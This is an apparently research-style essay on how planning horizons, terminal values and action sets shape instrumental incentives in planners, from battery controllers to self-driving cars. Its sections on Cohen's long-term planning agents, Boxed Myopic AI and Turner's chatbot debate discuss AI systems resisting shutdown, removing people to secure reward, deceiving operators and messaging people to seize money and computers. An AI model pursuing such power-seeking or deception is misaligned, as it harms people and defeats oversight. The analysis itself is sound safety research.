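The saving from information is often small because the information may turn out to be useless. Suppose a planner chooses at each step between two machines. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second has a 10% chance of being a machine that always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives nothing. One try reveals which. That try loses 0.5 on average, because the expected reward is 0.1 instead of 0.6. If the machine is good, the planner gains 0.4 on every later step, which averages 0.04 a step given the 10% chance. Trying the second machine is therefore worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds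 a threshold of 1 + 0.5/0.04 = 13.5 steps.

With H = 10, the planner uses the first machine. It learns nothing about the second, so it makes the same comparison on the next run and never tries the second machine. Hutter notes that even an agent with an endless horizon can settle on the worse option in problems of this kind, at any discount rate below 1. The earlier *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggests that most problems of balancing exploration against immediate reward disappear with a long enough effective horizon or a general enough prior.

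### Why many short windows don't make a long one

A planner that looks 8 seconds ahead and runs for an hour makes a new comparison each time it plans, and each comparison ignores everything beyond the next 8 seconds. For example, with H = 5, the resource with $d=3$, $c=3$ and $s=1$ saves 2 within the planner's window, which is less than the 3 needed to get it. The planner therefore leaves the resource alone, and one step later the numbers are the same. Over 1,000 steps the resource would save 997, but each planning run counts only the savings within its own 5 steps.

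Later runs cover later events, but sometimes too late to act on them. At 3 a.m., when the home battery's controller has to decide whether to start charging, its 12-hour window ends at 3 p.m. By 6 a.m. the window includes the first hour of the evening peak, but the cheap tariff has ended. A longer window would help if the price forecast stayed accurate, and so would a terminal value that included the value of stored energy.

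A planner that is run repeatedly can still reach a resource-rich state if a disturbance or the route of its ordinary task takes it part of the way. Suppose the planner with H = 5, which had no incentive to set out for the resource, ends up one step closer to it, with 2 steps and a cost of 2 remaining. The threshold is now 4, so the planner continues and gets the resource.

A planner can also accumulate a large resource in small pieces. Suppose a machine can buy upgrades one at a time, each of which takes one step, costs 1, and then saves 1 per step. The threshold for one upgrade is 2, so a planner with H = 3 buys one. If the savings add up, another upgrade is just as worthwhile the next time the planner runs, and after ten steps the machine has ten upgrades that together save 10 per step. If the same package came only as a single purchase that took ten steps and cost 10, the threshold would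 be 11 and the planner would never buy it. A short horizon therefore prevents gradual accumulation only when some stage doesn't recover its cost within the horizon.

### A prize that the planner never collects

A moving window can also make a planner put off collecting a reward forever. Suppose a prize is worth 1 now and grows by 1 each step until the planner collects it, which it can do only once. Waiting carries no penalty. With H = 3, the best plan is to wait twice and collect 3. After the first wait the prize is worth 2, and the best plan is to wait twice more and collect 4. The planner carries out only the first step of each plan, which is always to wait, so it never collects the prize. The same happens for every H of 2 or more, but a planner with H = 1 collects the prize immediately and gets 1.

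Hutter describes a similar case when discussing moving horizons, which he calls a "naive truncation" that can work in practice but can produce agents that keep changing their minds. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version in which the prize is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4, and never reaches 1. An agent with H = 2 still postpones forever and receives nothing. Such an agent can therefore postpone endlessly even when the prize is bounded, as long as the prize is always a little larger at the next step.

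The cause is time inconsistency, in which an agent's later choices depart from its earlier plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids this in every environment only if the relative weights it gives to any two future dates stay the same as time passes. A moving window changes these weights, because a reward H steps away counts for nothing in the current run and fully in the next. A fixed deadline keeps them the same, and an agent that must finish by step 100 waits until the last moment and then collects.

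For agents whose weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the only consistent scheme is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same discount rate for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, waiting one more step is better only while 0.9 times the next prize exceeds the present one. The agent is indifferent when the prize reaches 9 and collects at 10 at the latest. A receding-horizon planner that applies the same discount inside its window also collects by then. Its window still makes it inconsistent in principle, but Lattimore and Hutter show that cutting off a consistent discount has little effect if the cutoff is far enough away.

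Another remedy is for the agent to predict its own later choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. With H = 2, the game has two solutions, one where the agent collects at the first opportunity and one where it collects at the second. Both are better than never collecting. A standard receding-horizon planner doesn't predict its later choices, because each run optimises as though the agent would carry out the whole plan.

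How much this matters for real planners is less clear. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few games have rewards of this shape. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, one agent did keep postponing, though the cause was a hyperbolic discount, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. At each of 200 steps, the agent planned to take the small reward now and start along the chain at the next step, so it never started and earned 792.

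A planner can therefore keep a stockpile indefinitely without valuing the distant future. If stored goods gain value while unused and the planner receives reward only when it sells them, it may schedule the sale for the end of the window every time it replans, and so never sell. The stockpile then serves no purpose, although from outside the planner seems to be building up resources for the long term. The behaviour ends once the penalty for waiting exceeds the gain. A full battery gains nothing by waiting, so even a small storage penalty would lead the controller to use it.

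Lengthening the horizon doesn't always stop an agent from hoarding. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work and receives reward only on holiday. If it knows its lifetime is 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, and with no discounting, the agent puts off its holiday forever and receives no reward, although alternating two days of work with four of holiday would have given it reward on two thirds of its days.

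### Long-term planning as the dangerous property

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*), treat long-term planning as a central danger in advanced AI. An agent whose objective is to maximise reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they may withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They expect tests to miss the danger in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, so they propose barring developers from building them. Jakub Kraus, interviewing Michael Cohen on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, gave the article's definition of a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

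A simple calculation supports their emphasis on the horizon. Suppose every step of operation is worth 1, and a safeguard removes a one-in-a-million chance per step of permanent shutdown. Over 80 steps the safeguard is worth about 0.003. Over 80,000 steps it is worth about 3,100, nearly a million times as much, because a longer horizon contains both more chances of shutdown and more steps to lose in each. Cohen argued in the interview that an agent in control of its own reward would keep using energy to make interruption less likely, since the risk never reaches zero. With an 80-step window, nearly all of that energy would be worth more than the loss it prevented.

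A short horizon can be long enough if the planner gains power quickly. The threshold for H is not a fixed length but the time needed to get the resource and make up for what the planner gave up to get it. Suppose a program that allocates computing power plans one minute ahead and can raise its own quota within a second. If the larger quota speeds up its work at once, the program has at least 59 seconds to make up for what it gave up. It may therefore have a stronger incentive to acquire resources than a machine that plans a week ahead but needs a month to obtain anything useful.

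Boxed Myopic AI, Cohen's proposal for a safe agent, tries to maximise only the reward in its current episode and works in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends before the door can open, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. The short episode protects people only when combined with the sealed room. A self-driving car has no such barrier, and other drivers respond to its actions well within 8 seconds.

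The reply shows that a short-window planner can have an incentive to seize power that is close at hand. It doesn't show that such a planner would carry out a takeover that needs long preparation, since each stage would have to yield a net benefit within the window or happen for some other reason. But the ten-upgrade example shows that a series of short plans can sometimes produce a result that no single run would plan, so window length is an incomplete measure of the risk. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. By that measure, a car with an 8-second window may count as a long-running agent, because at ten steps a second it takes 36,000 actions in an hour.

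## How a terminal cost or learned value function extends a short horizon

The payoff threshold assumes that nothing after step H affects the planner's choice. A terminal value removes that assumption by scoring the state at the end of the window. If the score reflects what the machine could achieve from that state over the next hour or year, a planner that searches only a few steps can choose as though it looked that far ahead. A planner with a short window can therefore still have long-range incentives.

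### Why one step can be enough

Let $V^*(x)$ be the lowest total cost that any sequence of allowed actions can achieve from state $x$ over an unlimited future, with discount rate γ. The first action leads to the state $f(x,u_0)$, and all later costs depend only on that state and the later actions. The problem therefore splits into a first action and the best continuation:

$$V^*(x)=\min_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\big[\ell(x,u_0)+\gamma\,\ell(x_1,u_1)+\gamma^2\ell(x_2,u_2)+\cdots\big]=\min_{u\in U}\big[\ell(x,u)+\gamma V^*(f(x,u))\big]$$

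This is the Bellman equation. Its right-hand side is the problem that a planner with H = 1 solves if its terminal cost is $\gamma V^*$. The planner therefore picks an action that an optimal planner with an unlimited horizon could pick. Substituting the equation into itself gives the same result for H = 2, 3 and so on. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) uses this equation to connect the two fields, since both replace $V^*$ with an approximation and search a few steps before applying it.

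At the fork described earlier, a one-step planner that scores only the next state goes right for half of all reward functions. If it also counts the exact value of everything after that state, it goes right for 1/2 + γ/4 of them, as the optimal agent does. Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. Planners with short windows usually don't, but exact terminal values make their policies optimal.

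Designers rarely have the exact function. If their estimate is wrong by at most ε, each plan's score is wrong by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$, so the planner can prefer the worse of two plans only if their true costs differ by no more than $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. At γ = 0.9, this margin is 1.8ε for a one-step window and about 0.24ε for a 20-step window. A planner with a longer window can therefore use a less accurate terminal cost.

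### The resource example with a terminal value

In the earlier example, getting the resource took 3 steps and cost 3 in total, and having it then saved 1 per step. With H = 3 and no terminal value, the planner would incur the whole cost and save nothing within its window, so it doesn't get the resource. If the designer adds a terminal value of 5 for ending the window with the resource, the net gain becomes 5 − 3 = 2, and the planner gets it. A planner with H = 8 and no terminal value would calculate the same gain, because its window includes five steps of saving.

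In general, let $v$ be the difference in terminal value between having the resource and not having it. If the window is long enough to reach the resource, getting it lowers the total cost when

$$s(H-d)+v>c.$$

With H = 2, no plan reaches the resource, so a terminal value that rewards only possession has no effect. To affect the plan, it would also have to assign value to being one step away from the resource, as the exact value function does.

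The home battery's controller had a 12-hour window that ended at 3 p.m., two hours before the evening peak. Charging cost $1.20, and the stored energy would save $2.40 over the four peak hours. Any terminal value above $1.20 for a full battery at 3 p.m. would make the controller charge it at night.

An incentive to avoid being stopped can return in the same way. The warehouse vehicle with the 30-step window had no incentive to avoid the worker, because the stop would begin after the window ended. Suppose an exact terminal cost covers the next 10 steps. Being stopped adds 40$w_2$ to the terminal cost, while continuing the detour adds 10$w_1$ to the 30$w_1$ already inside the window. The vehicle then has an incentive to avoid the worker when $w_1$ is smaller than $w_2$, the same condition as with the 40-step window.

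### Why control engineers add terminal costs

Engineers often add a terminal cost to keep a system stable. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, give a simple example in which the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

$$x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k,\qquad \ell=u_k^2.$$

The cost penalises only control effort, so the optimal plan for any window is to do nothing, and the state grows without limit. With a terminal cost of $3x_H^2$ and $H = 1$, the best action is $u=-1.5x$, which halves the state at each step. Given a long enough window, a terminal cost of $ax_H^2$ stabilises this system for any positive $a$.

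This terminal cost gives the planner no reason to gather anything, since it only draws the state towards zero. It also doesn't have to match the true long-run cost. A terminal cost in a planner's code is therefore only a reason to check which states it assigns a low cost.

A terminal cost can also favour the wrong state. Grüne and Zanon point out that if ending in another state reduces the terminal cost by more than the extra cost of getting there, a plan that leaves the intended operating point has a lower total cost than one that stays. They treat this as a sign of poor design for stability, but a terminal value also creates an incentive to acquire something under the same condition.

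Engineers also use the end of the window to ensure that the next planning run will have an allowed plan. Lee's cart could finish a safe plan with no safe move left, because nothing in its problem required it to keep enough room to brake. A terminal constraint adds that requirement. The simplest version forces every plan to end exactly at the operating point. In Grüne and Zanon's comparison, this brought the system to that point somewhat faster than a terminal cost did. But they warn that with limited actions and a fairly short window, the planner may find an allowed plan from only a small set of starting states.

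### Stored water and energy

Without a terminal value, a planner gains nothing in its objective by leaving energy in a battery or water in a reservoir at the end of its plan. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) explains that surplus energy left at the end of the window is free energy the plan failed to use, and therefore imposes a terminal constraint on the battery's charge.

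Suppose a battery holds 4 kWh, electricity costs $0.20 per kWh throughout the planning window, and the price will rise to $0.50 afterwards. Without a terminal value, the cheapest plan empties the battery, because using the stored energy saves $0.80. With a terminal value of $0.30 per kWh, keeping the energy is worth $1.20, so the planner keeps it. It would use the energy within the window only if the price rose above $0.30.

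*Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms* (Girard, 2026) measured how much the choice of terminal value matters for a Norwegian reservoir. The simulation used real data from a year when water was scarce. The planner worked through the year one week at a time, with no data from beyond the end of that week. The table compares this planner's cost with the optimum for a planner given the whole year's data in advance.

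| Value of water at the end of each week | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| Based on one wet year | 69.7% |
| Average over 11 weather years | 0.25% |
| The same average, leaving out the scarce year | 3.07% |
| Exact value for the year being simulated | Zero, apart from rounding |

In the last row, a series of one-week plans matched a plan for the whole year, which confirms the Bellman result. The planner did worse with the wet-year value than with no terminal value, because water is worth almost nothing in a wet year and so the planner drained too much of it. Each week's plan ran to its end before the next began, so these figures may overstate the loss for a controller that replans every hour.

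A planner without a terminal value can also fail to build up a stock. Msaad and McAllister (2026), in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, simulated a small, efficient battery and a large, less efficient one for 24 days. When full, the large battery could meet demand for more than two weeks. A standard planner with a one-day window almost never charged it, and its electricity cost 54.6% more than the optimum.

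Msaad and McAllister then added a simple rule that charges the large battery when the price is low and uses it when the price is high. At each cycle, the rule sets a target charge for the end of the window. The planner must finish near that target, and a terminal cost penalises any remaining difference. With the same one-day window, the planner now used both batteries and came within 5.4% of the optimum. The rule alone was 39.6% above the optimum, so most of the improvement came from combining the rule with planning. The new planner stored energy that it would use only after its window had ended, although its actions and price information had not changed.

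Designers often set such values with a rule of thumb. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) multiplies the energy in a unit of water by the average electricity price, and counts the energy again if the water can pass through a second reservoir. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) plans 96 hours ahead and gives long-term storage a constant value taken from a long-run model. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (Göke, 2026) subtracts the expected value of the energy left in storage from the operating cost. In *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026), a terminal condition had the same effect as making the window about a hundred times as long.

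### Learned value functions

Reiter and colleagues note that designers can calculate the terminal value exactly for simple problems, such as a linear model with a quadratic cost. For harder problems they usually approximate it, often with a neural network that learns from experience. A common method is temporal-difference learning, which trains the network to match a target built from the next reward and the network's own estimate of what follows:

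$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,Q(x',\pi(x')).$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ is the estimated total reward after taking action $u$ in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, and $\pi$ is a learned policy that supplies the next action. Each update carries information back by one step. After many updates, the estimate can reflect rewards hundreds of steps away, even though each target spans only one step.

AlphaZero made the combination of search and learned values famous. DeepMind trained its network on games the program played against itself, and the network learned to estimate the final result from any position. The search uses this estimate as the terminal value at its horizon. According to Bertsekas, experts now credit the program's strength mainly to long search and less to the trained network. MuZero, its successor, also learned the model it searched with.

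TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, brought a similar design to simulated robots. It uses MPPI to search only three steps ahead in a learned model, then adds the value of the state it expects to reach:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^H Q(x_H,\pi(x_H)).$$

| Program | Search | What the value function predicts | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 800 simulations per move in training | Final result of the game | None |
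| MuZero on Atari games | 50 simulations per move | Discounted future score | 0.997 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3 steps | Discounted future reward | 0.95 to 0.995, higher for longer tasks |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a planner without a terminal value has to simulate further ahead to account for distant rewards, and errors in its learned model build up with each step. TD-MPC2 avoids most of that simulation by using a terminal value.

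Its successors keep the same basic score. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) and *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) both combine MPPI with a learned terminal value. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) trains its value network on several steps of reward at a time, using recorded rewards until they run out and model predictions after that. It also lowers the terminal value of states for which several value networks give different estimates. That matters because a search for the highest score tends to find states whose value the network overestimates. Without some correction, a planner can seem to have an instrumental incentive when it is only following an error in its value function.

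Physical robots use learned terminal values too. *TACTIC* (2026), which controls a robot arm that can touch objects along its whole length, succeeded in 6 of 10 maze trials with a learned terminal value and in 2 of 10 without it. Ten trials are too few to measure the size of the effect. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses a learned value to score every point along a vehicle's path, not only the last one.

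### What the value function predicts

A planner with a learned terminal value can look only as far ahead as its network learned to predict. In TD-MPC2, the discount factor γ therefore affects how far ahead the planner looks much more than the three-step window does. Hutter's effective horizon grows from 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95 to 138 at γ = 0.995. A resource that adds 1 to the reward on every future step is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 200 at γ = 0.995. The same three-step planner could therefore give up ten times as much reward to get the resource at the higher γ.

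These rates apply per step, so how much they discount a reward over a given time depends on how long a step lasts. In the earlier example, the car plans ten times a second and the charging station is five minutes, or 3,000 steps, away. At γ = 0.99, a reward that far away keeps less than a trillionth of its weight, so a learned value function would give the car practically no reason to drive there. At γ = 0.999 the reward keeps about 5% of its weight, and at γ = 0.9999 about 74%.

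The end of a training episode can also limit how far ahead a value function looks. AlphaZero's value function doesn't discount, so it can rate an extra queen highly even if the win is 60 moves away. But its prediction stops at the end of the game, and its training target includes no reward for being able to play another. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off because it benefits from playing more games. Similarly, if developers trained a driving planner on 15-second scenes and counted nothing after each scene, its value function would not reflect the benefit of more charge an hour later.

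The value also depends on which policy is assumed to act after the window. $V^*$ assumes the best possible actions, but TD-MPC2's network estimates the reward that its learned policy would collect. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) also trains its terminal value for the policy that proposes its action sequences. If such a policy never learned to use a resource, such as a spare battery, having the resource adds nothing to the estimate, even if the planner could use it well.

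### Values for one task and values across many

A value function learned for one task can reveal an instrumental incentive, but it can't show that the incentive is convergent. If a delivery robot's value function assigns a high value to a full battery, this may be because its only task involves long journeys. Testing for convergence requires comparing the same two states under many tasks.

Some value functions make this comparison easy because they take the task as an input. *TACTIC* gives its network both the predicted state and the goal. Hansen and colleagues trained one version of TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks and gave it a code identifying each task. A tester can keep the two states fixed, change the goal or task, and count how often the difference in value exceeds the cost of moving from one state to the other.

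Suppose reaching a charging dock reduces a planner's reward by 3 but adds 5, 4, 6 and 0 to the terminal value in four tasks. If the trip fits within the planner's window, the planner has an incentive to make it in the first three tasks. Getting a special gripper might also reduce the reward by 3, but add 16 to the terminal value in one task and nothing in the others. The gripper adds more on average than the dock (4 compared with 3.75), but it creates an incentive in only one task. Averages can therefore hide whether a resource is useful for most goals or extremely useful for only one.

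POWER is also an average over reward functions, so a designer who used it as a terminal value would build power-seeking into the planner. At the fork, the corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and "off" has 1/2. A one-step planner that scored only this terminal value would always choose the corridor, even if its task gave the highest reward for being off. A bonus for keeping options open could have the same effect if it outweighed the task reward.

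The choice of tasks limits what such a count can show. Some of TD-MPC2's 80 tasks require a simulated body to walk or run, which it would do badly after falling over. A high value for staying upright across the walking and running tasks would show convergence only among goals that engineers chose for robots, whereas the orbits in Turner and colleagues' theorems also include reward functions that favour lying on the floor.

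## What a small action set can reach

A terminal value can give a planner a reason to seek something it will use long after the window ends, but only if its actions can obtain it. The number of actions available at each step is a poor guide to whether they can. With five actions per step, there are 9,765,625 possible ten-step plans, which may all lead to nearly the same state or to very different ones.

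### Many sequences on a short stretch of road

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and chooses, ten times a second, among accelerations of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 metres per second squared. Over one second, each of the 9,765,625 possible sequences moves the car between 13 and 17 metres. Many sequences also end at the same position and speed. The final speed depends only on the sum of the ten accelerations, and the final position depends on that sum and on how early each acceleration comes, so there are at most 7,421 combinations of position and speed.

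Over 8 seconds, the number of action sequences grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁹, but the stretch of road where they end grows only from 4 metres to about 220 metres.

The reachable set after $k$ steps contains every state to which some allowed action sequence leads:

$$\mathcal{R}_k(s)=\{\,x_k \;:\; x_0=s,\;\; x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; u_i\in U\,\}$$

For this purpose, $f$ has to describe how the real world responds, including the people in it, not just what the planner's model predicts.

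A television remote with four arrows and a select button also offers five actions per step, so ten presses again allow 9,765,625 sequences. But ten presses can buy a film, delete a recording or restore the factory settings. On a six-by-six on-screen keyboard, each letter takes at most eleven presses, so five buttons are enough to enter any 30-character message in at most 330 presses. The car's engine, brakes and mass limit how much one action can change, and similar sequences end in similar places, but a keypress has no such limit because its effect depends on the machines and people that receive it.

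A planner's reach also depends on what counts as one action. A planner that chooses single button presses and looks 40 steps ahead may complete only three letters of a message within its window. If one action is a whole message, the planner needs only one step to send it. Such an action set can be bounded and still be very large, since an alphabet of 27 symbols allows about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters.

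To check a planner, one can list the resources, people and switches that its actions could affect within the window. A switch counts even if the planner can't operate it directly. The warehouse vehicle couldn't press or disable the worker's stop button, but it could drive out of the worker's reach. The table applies the check to four typical cases.

| Planner | Resources | People | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
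| Car, 8 seconds ahead | Road space, gaps in traffic | Nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | A stop control, through the person who operates it |
| Home battery, 24 hours ahead | Stored energy | Residents, if the supply runs short | Usually none |
| Warehouse vehicle, 4 seconds ahead | Aisle space, a dock close by | Workers in the aisle | Stop buttons beside the aisle |
| Program that types commands on a networked computer | Files, accounts, money, computing time | Anyone it can message | Its own process and permissions |

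If the planner uses a terminal value, the check has to cover the whole period that the value reflects, not just the planning window. An item within reach must still pass the payoff threshold.

### Who decides what counts as a state?

The theorems on power-seeking count outcomes, so they seem to depend on how we divide the world into states. At the fork described earlier, a planner that scores only its final state prefers one of the three rooms to "off" for 3/4 of reward functions. If "off" were twelve states that the robot could choose among, the share would fall to 3/15, or 1/5.

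Turner answers this objection in the post *MDPs are not subjective*. He argues that a developer who builds an agent has to decide how to encode its observations and actions. These encodings, together with how the environment behaves, determine the Markov decision process (MDP). One can therefore check the encoding to test a claim that Pac-Man's single "game over" state is really an enormous number of states. If the agent receives one "game over" screen, no reward function over its states can distinguish among the supposed variants.

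The post also quotes a harder example, in which a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads and the designer includes the blog in the state. No two histories can then lead to the same state, so the decision process becomes a tree. If every branch splits into the same number of new branches, and rewards are independent draws from one distribution, POWER is the same everywhere.

In the comments on the post, Turner and the commenter ofer argued about what this means for a salesperson chatbot. Turner considered a system whose state is the text so far and whose messages keep appearing whatever happens in the world. Nothing the customer does can then add to or reduce the messages it can choose from. The problem has the same structure as writing one string after another on a blank page, so there can't be a particular course, such as taking over the world, that most goals favour.

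Suppose a system sends three messages, choosing each from a list of five, and scores only the finished transcript. There are 125 possible transcripts, 25 for each opening message. If every transcript's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, each opening is best for exactly 1/5 of reward functions.

ofer had a different state in mind, one that records the position of every atom in an Earth-like world. Suppose the chatbot's reward is the money the customer pays. If some message would lead the customer to start a process that takes control of money and computers, an optimal chatbot would send it or something at least as profitable. It would also have reason to stop people from interrupting that process. The chatbot still only outputs text, but the text has consequences in the world that its reward measures.

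Turner replied that this describes one reward function, while convergence concerns most of them. His argument shows that a regular tree has no convergent means when every assignment of rewards to its branches counts equally. This is compatible with ofer's argument, which shows that a text system with a particular goal can have an instrumental incentive to gain control if the necessary message exists.

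Turner and ofer differ more on which goals to count. ofer objected that instrumental convergence shouldn't disappear when the only change to the world is an added log of past actions. Turner answered that the log makes many more goals possible, including arbitrary preferences for one sequence of actions over another. He agreed that the goals people would really give an agent are much more structured, so he still expected convergence in practice. ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely developers are to build a system that pursues them, with simpler goals getting more weight. Neither calculated the result, but for an engineered planner this is more informative than weighting all conceivable goals equally.

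The regular tree also poorly describes most deployed text systems, because an operator can end the session or change the system's permissions. Suppose one of the five openings makes the operator stop the chatbot at once. That opening now leads to one transcript while the other four still lead to 25 each, so the shutdown opening is best for only 1/101 of reward functions instead of 1/5. Turner accepted in the exchange that the possibility of shutdown makes the tree irregular and POWER unequal. An analysis of a text planner should therefore check whether anything in the world can add to its future options or remove them.

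### A text channel in a sealed room

A designer can also leave the action set large and prevent the agent's effects on the outside world from returning in time to change its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) apply this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* to Boxed Myopic AI, the episodic agent in a sealed room described earlier. At each step, the agent prints text of limited length on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the door opens, with zero reward for the remaining steps, or when it reaches a time limit.

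The agent therefore gains nothing by persuading the operator to do something outside, even if the persuasion would succeed. Cohen and colleagues call this an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which extends the work, describes it that way too.

The exception doesn't cover power inside the room. If an episode allows 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, the agent loses up to 40 units of reward, so it has an incentive to keep the operator there until the time limit. It also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. An operator who believes a faulty answer may use it outside, although the agent gains nothing from that. Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and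 error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal.

The room doesn't determine what the agent believes, either. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and its experience may fit two explanations equally well. The reward could be whatever the operator types, or whatever number the computer's memory holds. Someone could alter that number after the episode, so an agent that adopted the second explanation might try to persuade the operator to have it altered.

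Cohen and colleagues address the problem by changing the agent's prior, the weight it gives each explanation before seeing any evidence. An explanation that needs $\ell$ cells of memory to predict events within an episode gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, needing 20 more cells reduces the weight by a factor of about a million. They assume that an accurate explanation in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true one, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless explanations approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The guarantee does not cover the early episodes, and the algorithm would need far too much computation to run.

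An agent with access to networks and software tools has no such barrier. Its actions can affect outside systems while it is still working on its task, and those effects can return in time to change its reward.

### Reaching people by steering and braking

A self-driving car can't send text to other drivers, but they respond to its movements. According to an overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), the car's actions are steering angle and acceleration, which can lead a human driver to change lanes, slow down or speed up.

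Many planners ignore this. They predict where each nearby car will go and then plan around it, as if it were a moving obstacle. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead gave the planner a model of how a driver would respond to each candidate plan. They assumed that drivers act to maximise a reward of their own, and estimated this reward from examples of human driving. The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

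$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(s,u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(s,u_R,u_H)$$

Here $u_R$ is the car's plan, $u_H$ is the driver's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that the car replans at every step using model predictive control, and that the model assumes the driver takes the car's plan as given instead of trying to influence it.

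The planner merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move the driver to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. The team's user study suggested that they also worked on real people. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) later found that the method made the car more efficient than it was when it treated people as moving obstacles. The car also probed drivers, for example by inching forward at an intersection, to learn about their driving style or how attentive they were.

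Not all of this influence was instrumental. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) says that earlier work, apparently the 2016 study, included the negative square of the human driver's speed in the car's reward. Slowing the driver down directly increases that reward, so this behaviour is not evidence of an instrumental incentive. But the 2016 study also describes the car merging in front of someone to reach its own goal sooner, which is instrumental if the reward covers only the car's progress. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the same nested optimisation, also notes that a car maximising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the driver.

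In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the action set is even smaller. The car can't change lanes and chooses from a short list of trajectories, each with its own target speed. It meets a human driver at an intersection where whoever reaches the crossing line first has the right of way. The planner plans 5 seconds ahead, long enough for the car to get through the intersection, so the benefit of persuading the driver to give way falls within its planning horizon.

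### What a longer view of the other driver changes

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how a terminal value can let a planner with a very short horizon account for such influence. Their car plans only half a second ahead, in five steps of 0.1 seconds. Its terminal value comes from a simplified game between the car and a human driver that covers the next 5 seconds in steps of half a second. They solved this game in advance on a grid of up to 226,800 states, so the planner only has to look up the value.

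The car drove on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. Its reward covered safety and progress, and favoured being in the left lane, being ahead of the human and driving slightly faster than the human. The results below compare the half-second planner on its own with the same planner guided by the 5-second game.

| Manoeuvre | Half-second planner alone | With the 5-second game |
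|---|---|---|
| Merge from ahead of the human | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge from behind the human | Overtakes but doesn't merge | Overtakes and merges |
| Overtake from the same lane | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

The speeds help explain the difference. The car's target speed was 35 metres per second and the human drove at about 30, so at that speed the car would gain 2.5 metres in half a second, less than its own length. In 5 seconds it would gain 25 metres, enough to get past.

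How the car overtook depended on what the game allowed the human to do. In a version that assumed the human would stay in the left lane, the car moved right, reached 39.94 metres per second and returned to the left lane in front. In a version that allowed the human to change lanes, the car first drove up close behind the human, a strategy Fisac and colleagues call "tailgating", because the game predicted that the human would benefit from letting it pass. The car changed lanes only if the human stayed put. Its reward included nothing for making the human move over, so its incentive to do that was instrumental.

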